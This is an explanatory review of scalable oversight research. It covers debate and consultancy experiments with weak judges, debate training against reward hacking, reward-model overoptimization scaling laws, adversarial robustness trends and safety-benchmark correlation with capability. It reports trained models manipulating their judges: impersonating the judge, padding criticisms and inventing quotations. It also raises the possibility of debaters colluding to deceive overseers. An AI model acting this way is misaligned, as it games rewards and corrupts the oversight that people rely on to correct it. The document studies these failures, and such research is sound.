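Models roughly followed this pattern in a simple counting game with a known winning strategy. Engels and colleagues tested debate on four sets of questions. On one that tests truthfulness, the judge's rating rose with its general ability, but the debaters' rating stayed flat. Results were similar on a set of logic problems and on the story questions that Khan and colleagues had used. On the fourth set, both ratings were mostly flat.

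The flat debater line shows that more capable debaters did not fool the judge more often, which is reassuring, but they did not help the judge either. If they had, as in the earlier curve, their rating as the judge's opponents would have fallen. The improvement came from using better judges, and human supervisors will not improve just because the models do.

A wider gap usually makes oversight harder because the system's game rating rises with its general ability. Suppose an overseer and a system start with equal game ratings, and the system then gains 400 points of general ability. If its game rating rises by the same amount (a slope of 1), the overseer's chance of winning falls from 50% to 9%. If its game rating rises by a tenth as much (a slope of 0.1), the overseer's chance falls only to 44%. Debate should therefore suffer less than most oversight games, because its slope for the system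 is close to zero.

Engels and colleagues also considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Each step is easier than crossing the whole gap, but every step has to succeed. With the best number of steps, they estimated that nested debate would succeed 51.7% of the time across a gap of 400 points, compared with 50% for guessing the outcome of a single debate. They estimated a lower success rate against stronger systems.

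A judge can therefore become more accurate with stronger debaters and still fail more often at overseeing stronger systems. Suppose better arguments raise the judge's accuracy from 80% to 85%, but overseeing the stronger system takes three steps instead of one. If the steps are independent, the chance that all three succeed is 0.85³, or 61%. A plot of judge accuracy against debater strength would show the 5-point gain but not the 19-point fall in the chance of successful oversight.

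The 51.7% figure was calculated from fitted lines, and nobody ran the chain of debates it describes. The calculation assumes that the lines continue beyond the data, that each step succeeds independently of the others, and that the debaters oppose each other. Advanced systems might instead cooperate to deceive the judge. The estimate is too uncertain to use as a forecast, but it shows that developers need to know how accuracy changes with the gap as well as with debater strength.

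### Letting the models choose a side

In the experiments so far, the researchers told each model which answer to defend. In real use, a model would normally defend the answer it thinks is right. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* also tested this with "open" versions of both procedures. In open consultancy the consultant chooses its answer, while in open debate one debater chooses an answer and the other opposes that choice. The model chose correctly on 88% of extractive questions, 84% of closed ones and 71% of those with images.

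In open consultancy, judges were about as convinced by a wrong consultant as by a right one. In open debate, they were much better at noticing a wrong choice, although they also rejected more correct ones. Overall accuracy can hide this difference. In an invented example, a model answers 840 of 1,000 closed questions correctly. A judge who accepts 90% of its answers, right or wrong, is correct on 756 + 16 = 772 questions. If debate lowers acceptance to 80% for right answers and 50% for wrong ones, the judge is correct on 672 + 80 = 752. Accuracy falls by 2 percentage points, but the judge catches 80 of the 160 errors instead of 16. If those errors are dangerous, debate is the better procedure, even though a curve of overall accuracy would rank it lower.

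Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, focused on errors of this kind. In their version of debate, a proposer writes a solution and argues for it, a critic agrees or disagrees and explains why, and a weaker judge labels the solution correct or incorrect. Developers could use these labels as training rewards. If the judge approved a wrong solution, the reward would teach the model to produce more like it. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its solution without a critic.

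The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model has to work out the rule behind a set of grids. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed solution. The researchers scored the judge's labels by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct solutions and identifying incorrect ones. If 74% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 74% but a macro-F1 of 0.43.

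| Debater / judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge checks the claims, consultancy → debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% / 13% | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% / 29% | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
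| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

Where debate helped, it did so mainly by leading judges to approve fewer wrong solutions, and that error rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The gain depended on the instructions, at least for the larger Qwen pair. Giving the judge a simpler prompt reduced that pair's gain from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

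The gap in problem-solving ability did not predict which pairs would benefit. It was about 9 points for both the larger Qwen pair, which gained, and the gpt-oss pair, which did not. It was 13 points for the smaller Qwen pair, which did not gain either. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic had almost no advantage, and the judge often summarized its objections without testing them. (The last column of the table counts only cases where the judge's verdict was correct.)

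If this explanation is right, stronger debaters could improve or worsen the result. A stronger critic has more to offer a fixed judge, but its objections may be harder for that judge to check. Neither condition was met in the unsuccessful pairs, so the experiment could not separate their effects. The researchers derived the rule from the same five pairs it explains, and they present it as a hypothesis.

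### When the experts can change their minds

If a weak judge cannot follow an argument between two experts, it may help to have the experts settle it themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in July, in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Two models start with different answers. At each turn, they identify the claim their disagreement depends on and reconsider it, and each keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge then reads the exchange and decides.

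The researchers tested two pairs of experts on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, using only questions that exactly one expert in the pair had answered correctly. The table averages the results over the two pairs, three sets of questions and two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| Procedure | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Judge answers alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
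| Two consultants who argue independently | 57.0% |
| Collaborative resolution | 62.1% |
| Always accept the better expert's first answer | 64.6% |

On these questions, debate scored 30 percentage points higher than the judge alone, but no higher than picking at random between the two experts' answers, which would score 50% because one expert is always right. The collaborative procedure beat chance, but on average it did slightly worse than always trusting the stronger model in each pair. One pair, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, did about 3 points better than that rule, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did about 8 points worse.

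With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, collaboration beat debate by an average of 6.3 points when the judge was the weakest of three, but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger judges. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can learn from opposing arguments that weaker judges can't follow. They did not make this comparison for the other pair of experts because the judges in that case had nearly equal ability.

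A weak judge does well under this procedure mainly because it has little to do. The experts nearly always reached agreement, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Its accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on theirs, including when they agreed on the wrong answer, and an accuracy curve for this procedure would mostly reflect how good the experts were. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are trying to find the truth, which is reasonable for getting better answers from honest models, but scalable oversight also has to work when that assumption is in doubt.

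### Training on the result of a debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but the studies above used it only to judge the output of existing ones. In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues reported training with debate in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model learns to produce answers that another model, the judge, rates highly. The model may also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, so that its ratings rise while its answers get worse, which is called reward hacking.

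The researchers used mathematics problems at roughly the level of a national competition because they could check the answers. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the debate version, each problem went as follows.

1. The model writes a solution in the role of Alice.
2. The same model, as Bob, criticizes it.
3. The judge decides eight times whether Alice's final answer is correct.
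4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest. If six of the eight votes favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.
5. Training updates the model in both roles.

The baseline omitted Bob. For an upper limit, the researchers rewarded another copy of the model for correct answers directly.

Without a critic, the model learned to manipulate the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed about the same for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed close to its peak. This stability is the most useful result, because a developer who doesn't have the correct answers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

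The peak itself was only slightly higher, at 74.7% on new problems compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% with correct labels. Kenton and colleagues describe this as recovering 45% of the performance gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 0.45

The lower end of this gap is the accuracy of the baseline, a model trained without debate, whereas the original PGR formula used the supervisor's own accuracy. The judge solved 66.7% of the problems by itself, which gives a PGR of about 0.76 for debate and 0.56 for the baseline under the original formula. The 45% is the better measure of what debate added, but it isn't comparable with the PGRs from weak-to-strong generalization.

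Accuracy stopped improving about 40% of the way through training, still below the level reached with correct labels. Around the same point, later versions of Alice stopped doing consistently better against earlier versions of Bob, and Bob had stopped improving before that. The researchers do not know why. In a separate test, they rewarded Bob for persuading the judge of the true verdict. Bob improved only slowly, although he could learn to recognize correct solutions when trained to do that directly. At least part of the difficulty was therefore convincing the judge.

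Debate also needed restrictions on the players. In early runs without a word limit, Bob's criticisms grew longer until he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also stop a critic from explaining a complicated mistake. Kenton and colleagues think models trained through debate will probably end up exploiting the judge unless developers add such restrictions. They contrast their result with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which training improved accuracy but the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections.

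These findings weaken the simplest reading of the earlier curve, that more persuasive debaters are more useful. Bob became very persuasive when its arguments had no length limit, and the researchers had to impose one. Khan and colleagues might not have seen this because they used selection instead of training and limited the length of arguments from the start.

The researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, which made it easier to exploit. Letting Alice answer Bob then brought her accuracy almost back to the level that a single criticism had achieved with the normal judge. The arguments were disappointing, however, because Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and Alice replied with capital letters and accusations.

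The model's final answers improved anyway, which is enough for a mathematics problem with a known answer but would not be where people need to understand the reasons for a decision. Kenton and colleagues also found that training overrode an instruction to give wrong answers, but they call this a mild test, and they did not try it on a model that had learned to behave badly.

### People and models as judges

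Most of these studies used language models as judges because they are cheap and fast. If the aim is to help people supervise AI, the results matter only if people respond to debates similarly.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) compared human judges with weaker AI models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements about little-known developments in science and technology, such as whether there are safety concerns about mirror life. No text was hidden from the judges. The study had 507 human participants across five conditions. About half began with the correct general view of their topic and half with the wrong one. In the main condition, each person chose between two statements, read a debate about them and chose again.

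Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In a separate group, accuracy was about the same before consultancy (51.3%) and after it (48.8%). But the title's claim about AI models is too simple. The table shows how some model judges did when the researchers gave them no prior belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Significant change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
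| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The larger models probably knew many of the facts from their training, so they had little to learn from a debate. To make them more like the human judges, Carro and colleagues told each model to hold either a correct or an incorrect general belief about the topic. This reduced the larger models' accuracy before the debate to between 50% and 54%. GPT-4o then improved by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 10, both significantly, while the other three changed little. But a model told to hold a belief may not respond to evidence as a person who holds it would. The researchers also told each model to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons, so the result may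 partly reflect how it balanced the two instructions.

The human result is encouraging but not very reliable. The debate group's initial accuracy was below 50%, so guessing at random instead would have raised it by almost 9 points. Their final accuracy was about 9 points higher than the consultancy group's, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance, since the percentages imply groups of only 92 and 80 people. Carro and colleagues found a significant improvement within the debate group, which is weaker evidence than a significant advantage over consultancy would be.

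The first problem with using model judges to draw a curve is that they may already know most of the answers. A model that starts at 92% can gain at most 8 points, so its curve may look flat even on questions where debate would help people a great deal. The choice of judge can also reverse the conclusion. On the same questions, a researcher would find that debate helps if the judge were GPT-5.2, but that it does serious harm if the judge were Gemma-3-4B.

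Hiding a text from the judge avoids the first problem, since neither a person nor a model can already know what the text says. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, debate raised the accuracy of both GPT-4-Turbo and the human judges by 28 points over answering without help. Models may therefore be good substitutes for people when the judge lacks a specific piece of information, but they seem to be worse substitutes when the judge has to give up a mistaken belief or evaluate an argument with all the information available, which is closer to what human supervisors will have to do.

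Human and model judges could agree closely at one debater strength and still have curves with different slopes. Carro and colleagues used a single debater model, so their study contains no human curve. Khan and colleagues' tests with people had already suggested that the slopes differ. A model-judge curve is good evidence about people only if human judges have also evaluated debaters at several points along it. Researchers could have people judge a small share of the questions and use models for the rest.

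None of this applies when a developer intends to use a model as the judge, as Kenton and colleagues did. They suggest that a developer might well have each generation of models supervise the training of the next. A curve with model judges then measures the right thing, if the developer tests the judge it will use.

### Where the results conflict

The type of task explains much of the disagreement over whether stronger debaters help. The clearest gains came where the debaters had a text that the judge needed. But the type of task can't explain why Engels and colleagues found a flat line on the same story questions where Khan and colleagues found a rising one. The difference may come from how the two teams measured debater strength, since a model can be more capable in general without being more persuasive. Plotting the same debates against both measures would test this.

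Debate's record against consultancy depends largely on how researchers set up the baseline. Debate won easily when the consultant had to defend a randomly assigned answer. It won for three of five pairs when the consultant defended its own answer, and it lost by 8 points in the July study to two independent consultants, who argued for different answers without responding to each other. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that the critic's opening statement provided all of the benefit. In the pairs that gained from debate, removing the later rounds left between 94% and 99% of verdicts unchanged. As in Khan and colleagues' experiment, rebuttal seems to have added little once the judge had heard another view, and providing that view takes fewer resources than a full debate. The extra round did help in the August study, but during training with a weakened judge, where Alice could learn how to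 answer the critic.

Differences between judges are harder to explain. Very weak models usually gained no accuracy from debate or lost some, and so did some judges that were as strong as the debaters or nearly so. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between debaters and judge is neither very small nor very large. But their human judges improved, even though they assume these judges were the furthest behind the debaters. People may be worse than a model at answering a question and still be better at weighing two arguments about it. If so, a single scale of general ability would put human judges in the wrong place on the curve.

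## Scaling studies that measured the intended outcome as well

Kenton and colleagues could tell that their baseline model was getting worse while its reward rose because they had the correct answers to the mathematics problems. A developer usually has only the reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the gap between the two grows. (Gao later led OpenAI's work on sparse autoencoders.)

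They studied reward models, which predict people's preferences. Developers use these models to train assistants because asking people about every answer would cost too much. Reward hacking is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### A true reward and its stand-in

Human labels were too expensive for an experiment of this size, so a large reward model took the place of people.

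1. The researchers chose a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true reward.
2. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of these comparisons. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
3. A language model wrote n answers to a prompt, and a proxy picked the one it scored highest (best-of-n sampling, as in Khan and colleagues' debates).
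4. The gold model scored the chosen answer.

The horizontal axis shows how hard the researchers optimized against the proxy. They measured this by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the chosen answers' distribution has moved from that of the original model. For best-of-n it depends only on n (with natural logarithms):

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Gao and colleagues used its square root, d, and found that the true reward R followed

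R = d(α − βd)

Here R is zero for the original model, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly the improvement fades. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the true reward peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. The proxy's score kept rising, roughly in proportion to d when d was large, although the researchers could not find a formula that fitted it well.

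In the following example, α is 1, β is 0.25, and the proxy score simply equals d. These values are invented.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Proxy score (d) | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Increasing the number of answers from 100 to 60,000 raises the proxy score by two-thirds but lowers the true reward by a third, so a developer who plotted only the proxy score would see steady progress.

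Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, in which training changes the model itself, a slightly different formula, R = d(α − β log d), fitted better. The true reward again rose and then fell, but at much larger values of d, so d is not a fair way to compare the two methods.

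Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in true reward. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of equal width. Picking the answer with the highest proxy score then selects equally for quality and for noise, so the true reward rises half as much as the proxy score and never declines. It can decline only if the proxy's errors get worse as the answers become more unusual. For example, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, the proxy may learn to reward length, and strong selection will then find very long answers that are no better. Gao and colleagues think errors like this account for most of the β term.

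### What larger reward models and more data buy

As the proxies got larger, β fell smoothly, so the true reward peaked higher and at a larger d. If β halves and α stays the same, the peak is twice as high and occurs at twice the d. In the example above, it moves from a reward of 1 at d = 2 to a reward of 2 at d = 4. Reaching the new peak by best-of-n sampling would take about 24 million answers per prompt, compared with about 150 for the old one.

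This is better evidence for investment than a rising proxy score, because it shows how much a larger reward model improves the outcome. The size of the model under optimization mattered much less. A model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. That is some reassurance that larger models don't exploit a reward model sooner, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

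More comparisons also helped, but Gao and colleagues found no clean law for them. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one in September. If M is the number of comparisons, K the KL divergence that the developer allows, σ the spread of true rewards and p the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, then

gain in true reward ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

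The formula depends on M because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. In the paper's simplified model, the data contain no information about other answers, so a developer can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The best of m draws from a bell curve is on average about σ·√(2 log m) above the mean. The formula also implies that K should grow only as fast as log(pM). Beyond that, the comparisons can't support more improvement, and further optimization risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes.

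Aouad and colleagues measured how the peak true reward grew with the number of comparisons, M, which they varied from 600 to 300,000. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. A straight line in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak reward when the labels had no noise and about 95% to 96% when they did. A straight line in log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the exact formula is uncertain. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse.

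The returns on labelling are therefore poor. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold over the whole experiment raised √(log M) by only 40%, and doubling that final value would take about 8 × 10²¹ comparisons. Reaching the reported peaks also requires stopping at the right value of n, which the researchers found by looking at the true reward.

Both studies used a model as the source of truth, and models may share mistakes that people don't make. Aouad and colleagues propose testing human preferences and actual policy training next. Two other papers suggest that the rise and fall also occur when the outcome is not measured by a gold reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the same pattern on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the outcome is the share of correct answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024)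 found it in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments as the outcome. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted those results well, but the simpler best-of-n formula had a similar error.

Some methods partly address this problem. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, choosing among the answers more pessimistically kept improving accuracy as n grew. *Whether or Where?* (2026) notes that combining several reward models sometimes helps. But according to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), earlier work showed that training can still exploit a reward model if its errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that errors become rarer only slowly as they get larger. Gao and colleagues also warned that their laws might break down for models able to manipulate a reward model deliberately, which their own models were too weak to do.

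Gao's result applies to any metric that researchers optimize, including PGR in Anthropic's automated search. Researchers can't tell from a rising PGR in that search whether the true outcome has started to fall.

### When both sides improve

A defence can improve and still lose ground if attacks improve faster. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured both attacks and defences in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They tested models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as recognising spam. An attack added text to an input the model had classified correctly, and succeeded if the model then misclassified the input.

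The defence was adversarial training. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added the attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of these and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. However, the success rate rose smoothly as the attacker used more computing power, even against adversarially trained models, which weakens the strong case for investment based on the training-round curve alone.

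Howe and colleagues compared the two trends by plotting, on logarithmic axes, the computing power an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time against the computing power the defender had used for training. If the slope is s, doubling the defender's computing power multiplies what the attacker needs by 2^s, so at a slope of 1 the attacker has to double theirs too.

The slope was below 1 for every model size studied, and the defender did even worse when the attack differed from the one used in training. With a slope of 0.5, for example, if the defender uses 100 times as much compute, the attacker needs only 10 times as much to succeed as often as before. If the attacker also uses 100 times as much, attacks will succeed more often, even though the defence has improved.

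The slope does not show which side has more resources. A developer trains a model once to protect every input, while the attacker's figure covers only a single input. A well-funded developer could stay ahead of a small attacker for a long time, even with a poor slope. But attackers can keep trying, and a 2% chance of success per input gives them an 87% chance of at least one success over 100 independent inputs.

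Howe and colleagues were more hopeful about the longer trend. The curves were more favourable to the defender for larger models, and they suggest that if this shift continues as both model size and adversarial training grow, attacking a model may eventually take more compute than defending it. The largest model in their adversarial training experiments had under 12 billion parameters. Larger models were also more robust to a moderate change in the attack, but no size was reliably robust to the biggest change they tried.

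Without safety training, larger models were not always harder to attack. On the spam task, one model was easier to attack than another less than a fiftieth of its size. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) likewise found that larger models are not consistently more robust, and that more computing power predictably helps the attacker.

The slope gives a funder a reason to look for a different defence before paying for more of the same one. Gleave, one of the paper's authors, argued in the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* that the efficiency of defences is crucial. Howe and colleagues suggest finding training examples with less compute, which might change the slope, and combining several defences. They tested only adversarial training, so their result doesn't cover other defences a developer could use.

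### Safety benchmarks that follow general ability

Scaling curves often plot results against model size, and larger models are better at most things, so a safety score may rise without any contribution from safety research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how often this could happen. The title refers to presenting improvements in general ability as progress on safety.

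They began by giving each model a capability score.

1. Collect the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and language.
2. Rescale each benchmark so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1.
3. Find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. This is called the first principal component, and it accounted for 71% of the variation in the results.
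4. Use each model's value on that combination as its capability score.

They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability scores and each safety benchmark. The correlation is 1 if the two sets of scores rank the models in the same order and −1 if they rank them in opposite orders. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other, and the researchers considered anything below 0.40 low. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

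| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Answer questions about long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognise everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Give chat answers that people would like | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Make decisions without discriminating | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resist attempts to get round its rules | −0.31 |
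| Sycophancy | Avoid repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lack knowledge that could help make weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks they studied correlated closely with general ability. The correlation was 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, which they classed as a test of alignment with human preferences. Engels and colleagues later used Chatbot Arena ratings to measure general ability.

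Ren and colleagues could explain one of these correlations exactly. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the average squared difference between the model's confidence in its answer and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). This splits into two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + average of p(1 − p)

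where p is the chance that the model is right at a given level of confidence. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, while another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09. The second model looks much better calibrated only because it knows more answers. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. For the calibration error measured separately, the figure was 0.20.

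Khan and colleagues took their debate questions from QuALITY. Ren and colleagues argue that much work on scalable oversight uses such datasets and so tends to present general improvements in question answering as progress on oversight. This criticism doesn't fully apply to the debate curve, because the correlation of 0.89 describes models that read the passage and answered the questions themselves, while Khan and colleagues measured a judge who could not read it. General ability alone also can't explain why the consultancy curve fell while the debate curve rose.

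The correlations also have limits. They come from models released by 2024. The most capable of those models may also have had the most safety training, so a high correlation doesn't prove that ability caused the higher scores. The researchers also point out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. The relationship can change over time as well. They suggest that one set of deliberately misleading language questions may have measured something distinct in older models, but scores on it now track general performance.

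### Does it matter why the score rose?

The natural reply is that a safety gain is welcome whatever caused it. If a more capable model gives fewer false medical answers, fewer patients come to harm, whether or not a safety team was responsible.

Ren and colleagues largely accept this for individual properties. If a benchmark measures a desirable property and its scores rise with general ability, they expect the problem to shrink in future models and conclude that safety researchers should work on something else. They also deny that such gains make AI safer overall, because the same growth in ability increases the harm that malicious users could do with a model. The scores for weapons knowledge in the table support this.

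They disagree with the reply mostly about what the money adds. Suppose a benchmark score rises from 60 to 80 between a small model and a large one, and a safety technique raises those scores to 65 and 85. The curve for models with the technique climbs 20 points, but the technique contributes 5 points at either size. A funder should look at the difference between the two curves, which is flat here. If the technique instead raised the scores to 62 and 95, its contribution would grow from 2 points to 15, and there would be a good case for investing in it before the large model exists.

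A close link between safety scores and scale can therefore be a sign of success. Ren and colleagues say that researchers should judge a new technique partly by whether it makes safety scores improve with scale, since others can then work on different problems. This makes a high correlation ambiguous, because scale alone may have been solving the problem all along, or a widely used technique may have solved it.

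Howe and colleagues' experiments help separate these explanations for robustness. Larger models without safety training were only sometimes harder to attack, but among safety-trained models tested on refusing harmful requests, robustness rose steadily with size. The researchers attribute this rise to larger models learning more from each training example, an effect they had observed directly in adversarial training. The two groups of models were also tested on different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training. A better test would be to train models of several sizes with and without the safety technique, attack them all in the same way, and plot the difference in robustness against size.
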